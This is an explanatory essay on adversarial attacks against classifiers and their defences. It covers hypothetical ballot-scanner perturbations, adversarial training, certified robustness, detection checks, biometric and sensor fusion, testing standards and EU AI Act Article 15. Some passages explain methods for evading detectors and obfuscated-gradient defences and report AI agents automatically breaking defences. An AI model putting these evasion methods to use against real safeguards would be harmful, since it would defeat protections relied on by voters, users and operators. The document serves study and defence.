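Kaleel Mahmood's earlier work on elections provides the kind of example that Gilmer and colleagues could not find. American voters commonly fill in a small oval beside a candidate's name, and a scanner decides whether each oval is marked or blank. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) imagine that an attacker has compromised the company that prints the ballots. Because voters look at their ballots, the attacker adds a pattern to one candidate's oval that is faint enough for the oval to look blank to the voter, but the scanner counts it as marked.

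The attacker could also reuse the pattern, since all the ovals are supposed to be identical. White-box access is more plausible than usual, because the latest voluntary federal guidelines require manufacturers to publish how their machines classify marks.

The team trained six kinds of model on images of ballot ovals and attacked them. Printing and scanning greatly weakened the attack patterns, but some still worked well enough to affect a close race. Suppose that 1,200 voters leave a race blank and one candidate leads by 50 votes. If the attack makes the scanner read 5% of those blank ballots as votes for the trailing candidate, that candidate gains 60 votes and wins.

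This attack remains hypothetical. When the study appeared, no manufacturer had completed certification under the new guidelines, so details of their classification methods were unavailable, and the researchers used common models instead of copying a real machine. Officials who checked the paper ballots by hand would also see that the ovals were blank. A follow-up, *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), models the attack's effect on a whole election, but it also concerns machines that might use such classifiers in future.

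The known crimes support Gilmer and colleagues' view of attackers' methods, because the criminals did not need invisible perturbations. They also support Mahmood and colleagues' view that evasion has practical consequences, since the tax fraud and the phishing pages targeted working systems. The ballot study shows that invisibility could matter to an attacker, but no documented crime has yet depended on it.

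### What an attack costs

Researchers often measure the effort an attack takes by the number of queries it needs. Apruzzese and colleagues analysed a 2021 competition that shows this measure is incomplete. Contestants had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams got every page past every detector, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries.

By that measure, the winning team's attack took the least effort. But the winners were two Kaspersky scientists who finished on the last of the competition's 42 days, while the third-placed contestant worked alone and finished on day 12. The 42 days overstate the winners' work, because they waited to see how others did. Still, they relied on expert knowledge of web pages, while the fourth team probably saved labour by automating its many queries.

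Those queries would be harder to make on a real platform. At Facebook, the model that judges a post's content is the last of four layers of defence, after checks for automated behaviour, fake accounts and suspicious activity. A spammer who sends thousands of test posts may be blocked before reaching that model, and usually cannot tell which layer blocked them.

The information an attacker needs can also be hard to get. Eykholt and colleagues examined a published attack in which a hospital employee hides improper access to a patient's records from a detector by making extra requests as cover. With the complete access logs, the attacker could always hide the extra requests, but with partial logs this worked only 25% of the time. Even 30% of a week's log was about 24,700 requests, while a doctor who saw 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would know of about 140.

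Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said in 2022 that the expensive part for a criminal is building a tool that produces varied attacks without leaving a recognisable trace, not computing an adversarial example. In a hypothetical example, a phisher spends an hour on each page. Simple tricks get 30% of the pages past a detector, so each success takes about 3.3 hours. Computed attacks get 90% past, so each success takes about 1.1 hours, but building the tool takes 200 hours. The tool saves time overall only after about 90 pages have got past the detector.

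### Cheaper skill

AI agents that write and test code could reduce the cost of building such tools. The direct evidence from 2026 is still limited and comes from researchers.

*WildFakeToolBench* (2026) tests how well detectors of AI-generated pictures withstand attackers who rely on public advice. This advice is scattered across forums, photography tutorials and software sites, and much of it concerns ordinary editing. Language models can turn it into working image-editing tools. GPT-4o-mini, a small model released in 2024, proposed five settings for each tool and picture. The researchers kept the results that still resembled the original and ran them through six detectors. The models received no feedback from the detectors, so an attacker could prepare an image this way without building a surrogate detector or querying the real one.

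Specialised tools may still have an advantage. Shoaib, Muthusamy and colleagues (2026) compared a system called SPECTRA with AMIDES, a leading evasion detector set to raise no false alarms. The detection rate was 22.7% for SPECTRA and 69.9% for AMIDES, but SPECTRA outperformed five general-purpose language models.

Cheaper AI will not necessarily lead criminals to compute perturbations, because it speeds up simple tricks as well. If an AI agent cut all the phisher's working times to a tenth, the tool would still save time only after about 90 successful pages. If it cut only the time needed to build the tool, from 200 hours to 20, the tool would save time after nine. Better detectors could also make the tool worthwhile sooner. If simple tricks worked only 5% of the time, even the 200-hour tool would save time after about 11 successful pages.

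## Defences in the model and around it

A designer can change a detector to resist crafted inputs, or change the system around it so that one wrong decision does less harm. Most research concerns the detector. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) sorts the common defences for image classifiers into three groups: training the model to classify crafted inputs correctly, adding a second model that detects and rejects them, and cleaning each image of perturbations before classification.

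### Training on attacks

Adversarial training adds crafted inputs to the training data with their correct labels. Biggio and Roli see an early version of it in the spam filter that Dalvi and colleagues adapted to simulated spammers in 2004. For deep networks, Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a minimax problem, in which one side minimises what the other side maximises:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} J(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

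The inner part is the attacker's problem. For an image $x$ with correct label $y$, the attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$, no larger than $\epsilon$ at any pixel, that makes the loss $J$ as large as possible. The outer part is the designer's problem, which is to choose the parameters $\theta$ that make the average of these worst losses as small as possible. Training alternates between the two:

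1. Take a small batch of training images.
2. Attack each image with projected gradient descent, using the model as it currently stands.
3. Adjust the parameters to reduce the loss on the crafted images.
4. Move on to the next batch and compute new attacks, because the old ones no longer fit the changed model.

For a linear detector, the $L_\infty$ attack worked out earlier solves the inner problem exactly. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, this attack can shift the four-feature detector's score by 0.22 points. Training against this shift favours small weights. Biggio and Roli cite a proof that for linear support vector machines the minimax problem is the same as ordinary training with a penalty on the size of the weights. Deep networks have no such formula. Projected gradient descent finds a good attack but not necessarily the worst one, so the training gives no guarantee against attacks that a better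 search might find.

If the attack takes ten steps, adversarial training needs about eleven forward and backward passes through the network for each update, while ordinary training needs one. It also benefits from far more data than the original datasets contain. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 photographs, but the best model for it trained on an additional 300 million synthetic images.

That model leads RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defended classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. The table gives results from the leaderboard, with the ImageNet figures taken from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of tiny photographs, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes of larger ones.

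| Model and test | Largest change per colour value, out of 255 | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8 | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 8 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, best | 8 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, best | 8 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, best | 4 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The leading CIFAR-10 model dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked it first in June 2026. The ImageNet figure may be slightly too high because it comes from AutoAttack alone and the model uses a technique called MeanSparse. On CIFAR-10, an attack designed for MeanSparse lowered its figure from 75.28% to 73.10%.

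Adversarial training also makes models less accurate on unaltered images. Bunzel compared 186 defended models with undefended ones of the same or a similar design. The defended models were less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. About half of these comparisons used a similar design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the average drop on CIFAR-100 is 14.0 points, and the other two hardly change.

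A small difference in accuracy can mean a large difference in the number of errors. The best defended CIFAR-10 model gets 6.32% of unaltered images wrong, more than twelve times the 0.50% error rate of the best undefended model. Some of that gap comes from the network's design rather than its training.

The best model's accuracy of 73.71% under attack is an average over the test images. A real attacker may be able to choose which images to use. Even five randomly drawn images would give the attacker a 78% chance that at least one fools the model.

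The figure also applies only to the kind of perturbation used in the test. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points between types of perturbation for ten robust models. Gilmer and colleagues had already fooled an adversarially trained digit classifier by drawing a line across the digit. Adversarial training is still the most successful defence without a proof, but training against eight-level changes to every pixel will probably give a car maker little protection against stickers.

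### Guarantees from added noise

A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation below a given size can change the answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave such a proof for a method that works with any classifier. The system makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, classifies them all and returns the most common answer.

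If the classifier gives its top class to a noisy copy with probability $p$, the answer cannot change for any perturbation with an $L_2$ size below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

$\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For $p$ = 0.9 that number is 1.28, so with $\sigma$ = 0.5 the guaranteed radius is 0.64. This version of the formula is for the worst case, in which the remaining 10% all goes to one rival class. If several classes share it, the radius is larger.

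The proof works by finding the classifier that a perturbation $\delta$ would hurt most. That classifier turns out to be linear, with its boundary at right angles to $\delta$, and its probability for the top class drops to

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

In the example, a perturbation of 0.32 could reduce the probability from 90% to 74%, and one of 0.64 could reduce it to 50%, where the answer can flip. These are the largest possible reductions for any classifier that starts at 90%. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from the probabilities alone.

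Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a deep network, so the system has to estimate it from samples. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, the designer can be 99.9% confident that $p$ is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23 when $\sigma$ is 0.5. With 100,000 copies in agreement, the radius rises to about 1.9, so a hundred times as much computing increases it by only about half. A car that has to analyse many images a second doesn't have time to process either number of copies for each one.

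More noise gives a larger radius for the same $p$ but makes the image harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results show this trade-off. They chose the best noise level for each radius.

| Guaranteed $L_2$ radius | Correct, with the guarantee | Correct on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

These certified radii are small. A perturbation of size 1.0 can change a single pixel from black to white, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. A perturbation of size 0.64, spread evenly over all 150,528 colour values of a standard ImageNet picture, changes each value by less than half a level. The attacks in the ImageNet row of the RobustBench table can change every value by 4 levels, which gives an $L_2$ size of about 6.1, twice the largest radius here. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) also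 states that certified radii are typically smaller than perturbations people cannot see.

### Guarantees without sampling

Another approach limits how fast the model's score can change. If moving the input by a distance $d$ can never change the score by more than $K \times d$, where $K$ is called a Lipschitz constant, then an input whose score is $s$ away from the threshold is safe within a radius of $s/K$. For the four-feature detector, $K$ is the straight-line length of the list of weights, 1.16, and the score was 0.41. The radius is therefore 0.35, the same as the size of the smallest successful $L_2$ attack in the earlier table.

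Designers bound a deep network's constant by multiplying the constants of its layers, so the errors multiply too. If the bound for each of ten layers is 1.5 times too high, the bound for the whole network is 58 times too high and the guaranteed radius is almost nothing. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) avoid this by building the network from operations that preserve distances, which keeps the product tight. They scaled the method to models with one to two billion parameters, while most earlier ones had at most 32 million. On ImageNet, at a radius of 1, they improved certified accuracy by up to 8% over earlier models of this type. The guarantee is certain rather than very probable, and it doesn't need thousands of noisy copies of each input.

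*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the leading certified methods against $L_2$ perturbations. Their guarantees have little bearing on most of the attacks in this subject. Both methods guarantee that a small enough change to the input will not change the model's answer, but that answer may already be wrong. The guarantees apply to the pixels that reach the model, and turning a sign by a few degrees changes those pixels by far more than any certified radius. A sticker that covers 20 by 20 pixels and changes each colour value by half its range has an $L_2$ size of 17. The guarantees also do not cover moulded fingers or AI-generated videos, which are not small changes to a legitimate input.

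### Rejecting strange inputs

A system can also refuse to classify an input that looks unlike its training data. The iCub's rejection rule did this, but it failed when larger perturbations gave an image the features of a different object. Biggio and Roli point out that no classifier using those features can then tell the altered image from a real image of that object, so the designer has to retrain or redesign the layers that compute them.

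Such a rule needs a way to measure how unusual an input is. *GraphRectify* (2026) describes several, including estimates of how densely the training examples fill each region of a hidden layer. Another is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how much each feature normally varies, so a shift of 1 counts for much more in a feature with a standard deviation of 0.1 than in one with a standard deviation of 2. Other designers train a second network to distinguish crafted inputs from ordinary ones.

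Checks like these often do well against attackers who don't know about them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten checks from seven recent papers against three kinds of attacker: one unaware of the check, one who knew it completely, and one who knew how it worked but had to train a surrogate. But six of the ten were much less effective than believed even against the unaware attacker using a strong method.

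Three of the checks used a network trained to recognise crafted inputs. Two of them were very similar, and on handwritten digits they caught 98.5% and 98% of the inputs from an attacker unaware of the check. On CIFAR-10, which their designers had made no claims about, these two caught 70% of the crafted images only by also flagging 40% of ordinary ones.

To beat one of these checks knowingly, Carlini and Wagner merged it with the classifier into a single model. If the classifier has $N$ classes with scores $Z_F(x)_i$, and the check's output $Z_D(x)$ is positive when it considers the input crafted, the merged model has an extra class with the score

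$$G(x)_{N+1}=(Z_D(x)+1)\cdot\max_j Z_F(x)_j$$

Suppose the highest ordinary class score is 8. If the check outputs 0.5, the extra class scores 12 and the merged model rejects the input. If the check outputs −0.5, the extra class scores only 4 and the model doesn't reject the input. The attacker then runs a standard gradient attack on the merged model and aims for a wrong ordinary class. An input assigned to that class has fooled the classifier and passed the check.

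The attack succeeded every time, with an average perturbation of 2.31, compared with 2.05 without a defence. A direct attack with an average perturbation of 2.26 evaded the other trained check, which was already part of its classifier. Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten checks. Five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images such as digits.

### Defences that fell to adaptive attacks

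Defences have a poor record against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* recounts that Anish Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine defences from a leading 2018 conference relied on obfuscated gradients. These seven left the model vulnerable but made its gradient useless for guiding a standard attack, for example by adding a step that rounds the input. Florian Tramèr and colleagues later broke thirteen more defences, published between 2018 and 2020. Carlini, Rando and colleagues count over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

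Attackers can get around many obfuscated gradients with a simple technique. They run the real defence when computing the model's answer, but replace the troublesome step with a smooth approximation when working backwards to find the gradient. For example, rounding 0.31 to 0.3 barely changes the input, so the attacker can calculate the gradient as if the rounding step changed nothing. The attack that lowered MeanSparse's score used this technique.

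RobustBench invites outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks because designers might otherwise tune their defences to AutoAttack, its standard set of attacks. One defence in the CIFAR-10 list had an accuracy of 71.28% under AutoAttack, which fell to 64.20% when researchers added attacks transferred from the model it was built on. Three other published defences have less than 0.3% accuracy left. A score on a fixed test is an upper limit on security because adding more attacks can only lower it.

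Breaking defences has become partly automatic. Carlini, Rando and colleagues started from 612,495 papers, found 211 varied defences with public code, and got those from 46 papers to run. They then asked AI agents to write attacks. The final version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports that the best combination of agents broke 37% of these defences and 87% of a set rewritten as exercises for students. The agents used models from 2025, such as Claude Opus 4, so the 37% is a low estimate for late 2026. An agent may also fail because old research code is hard to work with, so the other 63% of defences aren't necessarily sound.

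More recent papers usually include an adaptive attack on their own defence, which is progress, but designers have little incentive to find the best attack. *Learning to Verify* (2026) tested a new check against attacks aimed directly at its score, with the threshold set to reject 5% of ordinary images. The new check did better than the older ones it was compared with. However, in matched tests, a variant without the "signatures" that give the method its name was better at separating crafted images from ordinary ones, so it is unclear what the signatures contribute.

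*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* describes a different defence, which looks for suspiciously similar queries. The paper reports that an adaptive attack called OARS succeeded against this defence, but only by adding a lot of noise, which it says defeats the purpose. That depends on the attacker, since the phishers and pirates in the previous section did not need their changes to be invisible. The noise would matter if a human moderator saw every picture, but it might not matter against an unattended filter.

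Defences for language models have the same problem, even after a decade of examples. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences tested, though many had shown attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a check that withstands adaptive attacks may be impractical if crafted inputs are rare. Suppose one input in 10,000 is crafted, and the check catches 95% of crafted inputs and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. In a million inputs, it catches 95 of the 100 crafted ones and also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 ordinary ones. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms, or 0.94%, are correct.

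The table varies these assumptions. The check catches 95% of crafted inputs in every row.

| Crafted inputs | False alarm rate | Alarms per million inputs | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 50,090 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10,094 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 195 | 49% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 19,400 | 49% |

Research papers mostly use false alarm rates near the top of this table or above it. *Learning to Verify* uses a 5% rate, and *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) reports results at rates from 5% to 50%. These rates are useful for comparing methods, but at 50% a system would turn away half of its honest users.

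The consequences of an alarm matter as much as how often it is right. 10,000 false alarms in a million checks may be tolerable if the system just asks the customer to take another photograph, but not if each one locks an account or stops a car. The last row shows that the same check can be worth having where attacks are common, such as on a platform that fraudsters target every day.

### Two biometrics at one door

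An attacker can sometimes fool a system that checks two biometrics by faking only one, depending on how the system combines the scores, though designers often assume that two are much harder to fake. For example, a hypothetical door might score a fingerprint and a face from 0 to 1 each and open if the sum is at least 1.0. An impostor presents a good fake of an employee's finger, which scores 0.8, and their own undisguised face, which scores 0.25. The sum is 1.05, so the door opens, because the high score for the finger makes up for the low one for the face.

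If the door also requires each score to exceed 0.5, the face fails and the door stays shut. The price is more rejected employees. If the fingerprint test wrongly rejects 3% of them and the face test 2%, and the errors are independent, the share who fail at least one test is

$$1-(0.97\times 0.98)=0.0494$$

or about 5%. In a building with 1,000 employees, that is roughly 49 people each morning. The errors may not be independent, since a worker who arrives in winter with cold fingers and a scarf might fail both tests at once, and then the total would be lower.

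Earlier researchers had raised the same concern without making any fakes, by assuming that a fake scores exactly as well as the genuine trait. In 2012 Biggio and colleagues tested that assumption with actual fakes on systems that combined faces and fingerprints. They confirmed that an attacker could get in by faking a single trait, but found the assumption often too pessimistic, because actual fakes tended to score lower than the traits they copied. In the invented door example, a fake finger that scores 0.6 brings the sum to only 0.85, which is too low to let the impostor in.

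A designer who expects perfect fakes will choose a stricter rule than necessary and reject more employees. In later work, Biggio and colleagues modelled a range of fakes, from poor to nearly perfect, so that a designer could estimate how well each rule would work against fakes that nobody had yet made. This is a better basis for choosing a rule than assuming either extreme, though it depends on future fakes falling within the range.

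### Several sensors on one car

Car designers face the same choice, but in a car both kinds of error can cause a crash. The table compares three rules, assuming that each sensor misses 5% of real obstacles and reports a false one 1% of the time, and that the sensors' errors are independent. The last two columns assume that an attacker completely controls one sensor.

| The car reacts if | Misses, no attack | False obstacles, no attack | Misses, one sensor blinded | False obstacles, one sensor spoofed |
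|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two sensors reports an obstacle | 0.25% | 2% | 5% | 100% |
| Both of two sensors report it | 9.75% | 0.01% | 100% | 1% |
| At least two of three sensors report it | 0.7% | 0.03% | 9.75% | 2% |

If a car with two sensors reacts to either one, an attacker who can spoof the lidar can always stop it. If the car waits for both sensors to agree, an attacker who can blind the lidar can always hide an obstacle from it. A third sensor prevents both of these failures from being certain, but the car then misses almost one obstacle in ten while one sensor is under attack.

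The calculation assumes that the attacker can reach only one sensor. Yulong Cao and colleagues showed in 2021 that this assumption is unsafe by computing a shape for a solid object, such as a traffic cone, that software combining camera and lidar data would fail to detect. Shape affects both sensors because it changes where the laser pulses land and how the surface looks in a picture. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on driving software that the researchers could study in full, and in simulation the car hit the object every time. They also printed objects and recorded them with real sensors, but the collisions happened only in the simulator.

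Adding sensors is therefore most useful when they measure different things. Thermal cameras respond to heat, which a printed pattern barely affects. Two cameras side by side, or two models that read the same image, share most of their weaknesses. The medical agent described earlier had this flaw because both of its components read the same false text. Biggio and Roli warn that combining classifiers badly can even reduce security.

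### Retry limits and human review

A limit on attempts is easy to add and stops attackers from practising on the target, though the fingerprint calculations showed that it does nothing against a fake that works the first time. It also suits a door better than a car, because a car has to keep reading road signs as it drives.

Human review is an obvious remedy for perturbations that people do not notice, because the reviewer still sees the stop sign or the tumour. It helps little against a convincing imitation, which may fool the reviewer too. There can also be too many alarms to check. If each of the 10,094 alarms in the first example takes 30 seconds, reviewers spend 84 hours to find 95 crafted inputs.

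Reviewing only alarms misses every attack that got past the detector, so an operator can also check a random sample of accepted inputs. If reviewers examine 1% of these inputs and always recognise a crafted one, they have a 63% chance of finding at least one of a hundred that got through, but only a 1% chance of finding a single one. Random checks can therefore expose repeated fraud, but they will almost certainly miss an intruder who needs to get in only once. Biggio and Roli agree that experts should verify a detector's decisions, but they consider how to organise this an unsolved problem.

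### Secrecy and randomness

Operators can hide the model, its training data and its scores. Biggio and Roli call this security by obscurity and list other options, such as collecting training data at unpredictable times and places, or using a combination of classifiers that is hard to reconstruct. Secrecy makes attacks harder, but attackers can partly get around it by using surrogate models. In RAND's experiment, an attacker who knew neither the training data nor the design did nearly as much damage as one who knew everything.

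Some services slightly alter the scores they return to mislead attackers searching by trial and error. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) found that adaptive attacks could bypass even the leading defences of this kind. It proposes a replacement, but notes that researchers have hardly explored adaptive attacks by outsiders who can only send queries, so the replacement has had little independent testing.

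*Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues, 2016) treats evasion as a game in which the designer draws the detector's parameters at random from a chosen distribution. Even an attacker who knows the distribution doesn't know which parameters were drawn, and so has to make more changes to be equally sure of success. On handwritten digits, spam and malicious PDF files, this method gave a better balance between caught attacks and false alarms than earlier secure classifiers, even against attacks that differed from those assumed in the design.

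Randomising a defence helps less if the attacker can try again. Suppose a system picks one of two detectors at random for each attempt, and a crafted input fools only one of them. The input has a 50% chance of getting through on the first try, and an 87.5% chance of getting through at least once in three tries. A randomised defence should therefore also limit retries.

### Retraining after an attack

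Some attacks will succeed, and fast retraining is meant to shorten the time for which they work. Biggio and Roli suggest that defenders learn of new attacks early by sharing data and running honeypots, which are deliberately vulnerable online services that attract spam and malware for study. Defenders then add the new examples to the training data, ideally with the help of software that detects when incoming inputs start to change.

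How much fast retraining helps depends on how often the attacker repeats the attack. If a spammer sends 1,000 disguised messages a day and 90% get through, retraining after one day limits the damage to 900 messages, while retraining after two weeks allows 12,600. Either would be too late to stop a burglar who needs a door to open only once. Retraining on one attack may also give little protection against a different one. RAND's radar model recovered almost fully, but only against the simulated reflector it had just trained on.

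Retraining also exposes the detector to poisoning, because attackers produced some of the new data. Biggio and Roli recommend removing outliers from the new examples before training, since poisoned data must differ from the rest to have any effect. A new kind of attack is an outlier too, so a defender who removes outliers automatically may throw away the examples the detector most needs.

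## Testing standards and legal duties

A buyer can rarely tell from a vendor's description whether a detector will withstand an attack. An independent test gives better evidence, and some laws now require one. Biometrics has the most developed tests, with separate tests for fakes shown to a sensor and for false data inserted after the sensor.

### Fakes in front of the sensor

ISO/IEC 30107-3 is the international standard for testing liveness detectors. It covers how laboratories test and report, and leaves the design of the detector to the manufacturer. A laboratory first chooses several types of fake, which the standard calls species. All the fakes in a species come from the same production method, such as nylon masks printed with different people's faces. The laboratory presents each fake to the sensor and records the detector's decision. For a species with $N$ presentations, the share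 of fakes accepted as real is

$$\text{APCER}=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{Res}_i$$

where $\text{Res}_i$ is 1 if the detector classifies presentation $i$ as an attack and 0 if it does not. The laboratory reports each species separately, because an average can hide one material that often works, as it did in the LivDet tests of complete devices. It also tests real people to find the BPCER.

The standard sets no pass mark, and real tests can be small. Biometric Update's *BixeLab testing activity highlights expansion of biometric assurance* describes a test of the TrueID SDK, an identity-checking product, with 100 attacks using four species of fake and 40 genuine attempts by eight people. The choice of species matters as much as the number of attacks, since the best LivDet entries of 2021 did far worse on unfamiliar fakes. ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023) recommends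 testing in rounds to find out which fakes work. This is closer to how a real forger behaves than testing with a single fixed set.

### False data behind the sensor

The standard covers only attacks at the capture device and excludes overall system security (ISO/IEC, 2023). Testing a product under it would therefore not show whether the videos from the Hangzhou case could get past that product. CEN, a European standards body, published a specification for injection tests, CEN/TS 18099, in 2024. The new edition, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (CEN, 2026), leaves presentation attacks to the ISO/IEC standard, so a product needs both tests.

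An international version, ISO/IEC 25456, is in preparation. Its first working draft, *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), separates the false sample, such as a face-swapped video, from the method of inserting it, such as a virtual camera. It proposes three levels of evaluation.

| Level | Types of false sample | Methods of insertion | Time for the whole evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
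| Basic | None, only a statement of conformity | None | Self-assessment, or 2 to 3 person-days at a laboratory |
| Substantial | At least 10 | At least 2 | 25 person-days |
| High | At least 15 | At least 3 | At least 30 person-days |

At the upper two levels, some attacks must be missing from the product's own list of threats. The laboratory looks for an attack that works and does not estimate how often attacks succeed. One success identifies a vulnerability, and repeating it once shows that an attacker could exploit it. The laboratory also checks that the product accepts genuine users, and the draft suggests that a product should not pass if it rejects more than about 15% of them.

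The laboratory then gives each successful attack points for difficulty, scoring the work of finding it and the work of repeating it separately. If experts in several fields need more than 25 days to find an attack, the attack gets 17 points for time and expertise. If an untrained person can then repeat it within an hour, repetition adds no points for either. If the same experts need another 25 days or more to repeat it, repetition adds 16 points, for a total of 33. Other criteria, such as inside knowledge of the product, add more. A lower total means an easier attack, so an attack that anyone can reuse, like the strings that defeated Cylance's antivirus product, counts as a greater threat.

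An attack that scores 40 points or more is rated "high", and under the draft, attacks rated above the level of the evaluation do not count toward the result. A product could therefore pass at the substantial level even if the laboratory had broken into it with a high-rated attack. The developer decides whether to publish the report, so a buyer should ask to see it. According to the draft, an attack's rating can change over time. If better tools make a 42-point attack easier, a certificate from the previous year may no longer be reliable.

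In October 2026, the French company Idemia Public Security announced the result of an injection test that BixeLab had carried out on the company's WebCapture SDK. The product blocked every attack, according to Burt (2026), in *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation*. In its release, the company calls the result independent validation against deepfakes and biometric fraud (IDEMIA Public Security, 2026). A month earlier, Burt (2026), in *Advance.AI targets regional growth as SE Asia’s local IAD provider*, had counted eight providers that had passed independent injection tests.

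The institutions behind these tests are still new. NVLAP, the US laboratory accreditation programme, did not yet accredit tests under CEN/TS 18099 when BixeLab examined Advance.AI's product, so BixeLab described its evaluation as "in close alignment" with the specification. The field is also small. Carta (2025, *Injection attack*) edits both the European specification and the international draft, and directs a laboratory that sells the tests. Few people know the subject better, but a laboratory director also has a financial interest in which tests the standard requires companies to buy.

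### What a perfect score proves

A product that blocks every attack in a test may still have a success rate above zero for the attacker. As with repeated tries at a fingerprint reader, the chance that $n$ independent tries all fail is $(1-p)^n$, where $p$ is the success rate of a single try. The largest $p$ that would still produce a perfect score at least 5% of the time is

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

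If 300 attempts all fail, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 0.99%, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as one in a hundred. At that rate, if fraudsters made 10,000 attempts a year, about 100 would succeed.

Another BixeLab test shows how the limit rises for narrower claims. ID Tech Wire (2026) reports that a product from Aware blocked all 600 injection attacks, which used ten types of false sample and four methods of insertion. The table assumes the laboratory divided the attacks evenly.

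| Claim about | Tries | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All the attacks together | 600 | 0.5% |
| One method of insertion | 150 | 2.0% |
| One type of false sample | 60 | 4.9% |
| One type inserted by one method | 15 | 18% |

The tries may also not be independent. If a detector always gives the same answer to the same type of false sample, 60 tries with one type give no more information than one try. The 600 attacks would then amount to at most 40 tries, one for each combination, and the overall limit would be 7.2%. If the method of insertion also made no difference, the limit would be 26%.

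Even these limits apply only to the attack methods the laboratory tested. The laboratory does not draw those methods at random from everything criminals will try, so no number of blocked attempts can establish a limit for an untested method, which may succeed every time.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its fifth paragraph, as published on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, covers evasion. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

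The article does not specify how strong an attack the system must withstand, which attacks to test or what error rate is acceptable. Providers must declare accuracy in the instructions for use, but the article does not explicitly require them to declare accuracy under attack. A provider could therefore report 95% accuracy for a detector whose accuracy falls to zero under a white-box attack. Finck (2025) identifies legal problems and shortcomings in these provisions and aims to inform the technical standards meant to supply the missing detail.

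Paragraph 5 first addresses attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's outputs. An intruder in a hospital's network is clearly an unauthorised third party, but a dermatologist who perturbs photographs before submitting them is an authorised user, so a court might have to decide whether the duty covers that attack. The later wording about inputs designed to cause mistakes does not specify who made them.

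### Which detectors the Act covers, and when

These duties were to apply from August 2026. Technical standards and national authorities were not ready, so the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties. The table shows how the rules now in force apply to the detectors in earlier sections.

| Detector | Position under the Act | Article 15 applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Software that searches camera footage for a suspect's face | High-risk use listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
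| Diagnostic software that needs outside certification as a medical device | High-risk product under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Phone unlocking, a bank's face login, a fingerprint lock at an office | Outside the high-risk biometric class | Does not apply |
| A car's detection of signs and obstacles | Left mainly to vehicle law | Does not apply directly |
| Spam filter | Minimal risk | Does not apply |
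| Target recognition used only by armed forces | Exempt | Does not apply |

The third row leaves out many of the systems that biometric attackers target. The text of Annex III reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I* excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be. The examples on the European Commission's *Biometrics* page also exclude entry systems that compare faces or fingerprints with a database of people who agreed to register. Such an entry system at a shared office is therefore outside the class even though it searches many records. Slides from the AI Office (2025) give spam filters as an example of AI with no rules under the Act.

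The dates also have exceptions. A provider that sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. This could discourage a company from redesigning a weak detector, since a significant change would trigger the full requirements. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Commission may also limit how Article 15 applies to medical devices where medical device law already gives equivalent protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases.

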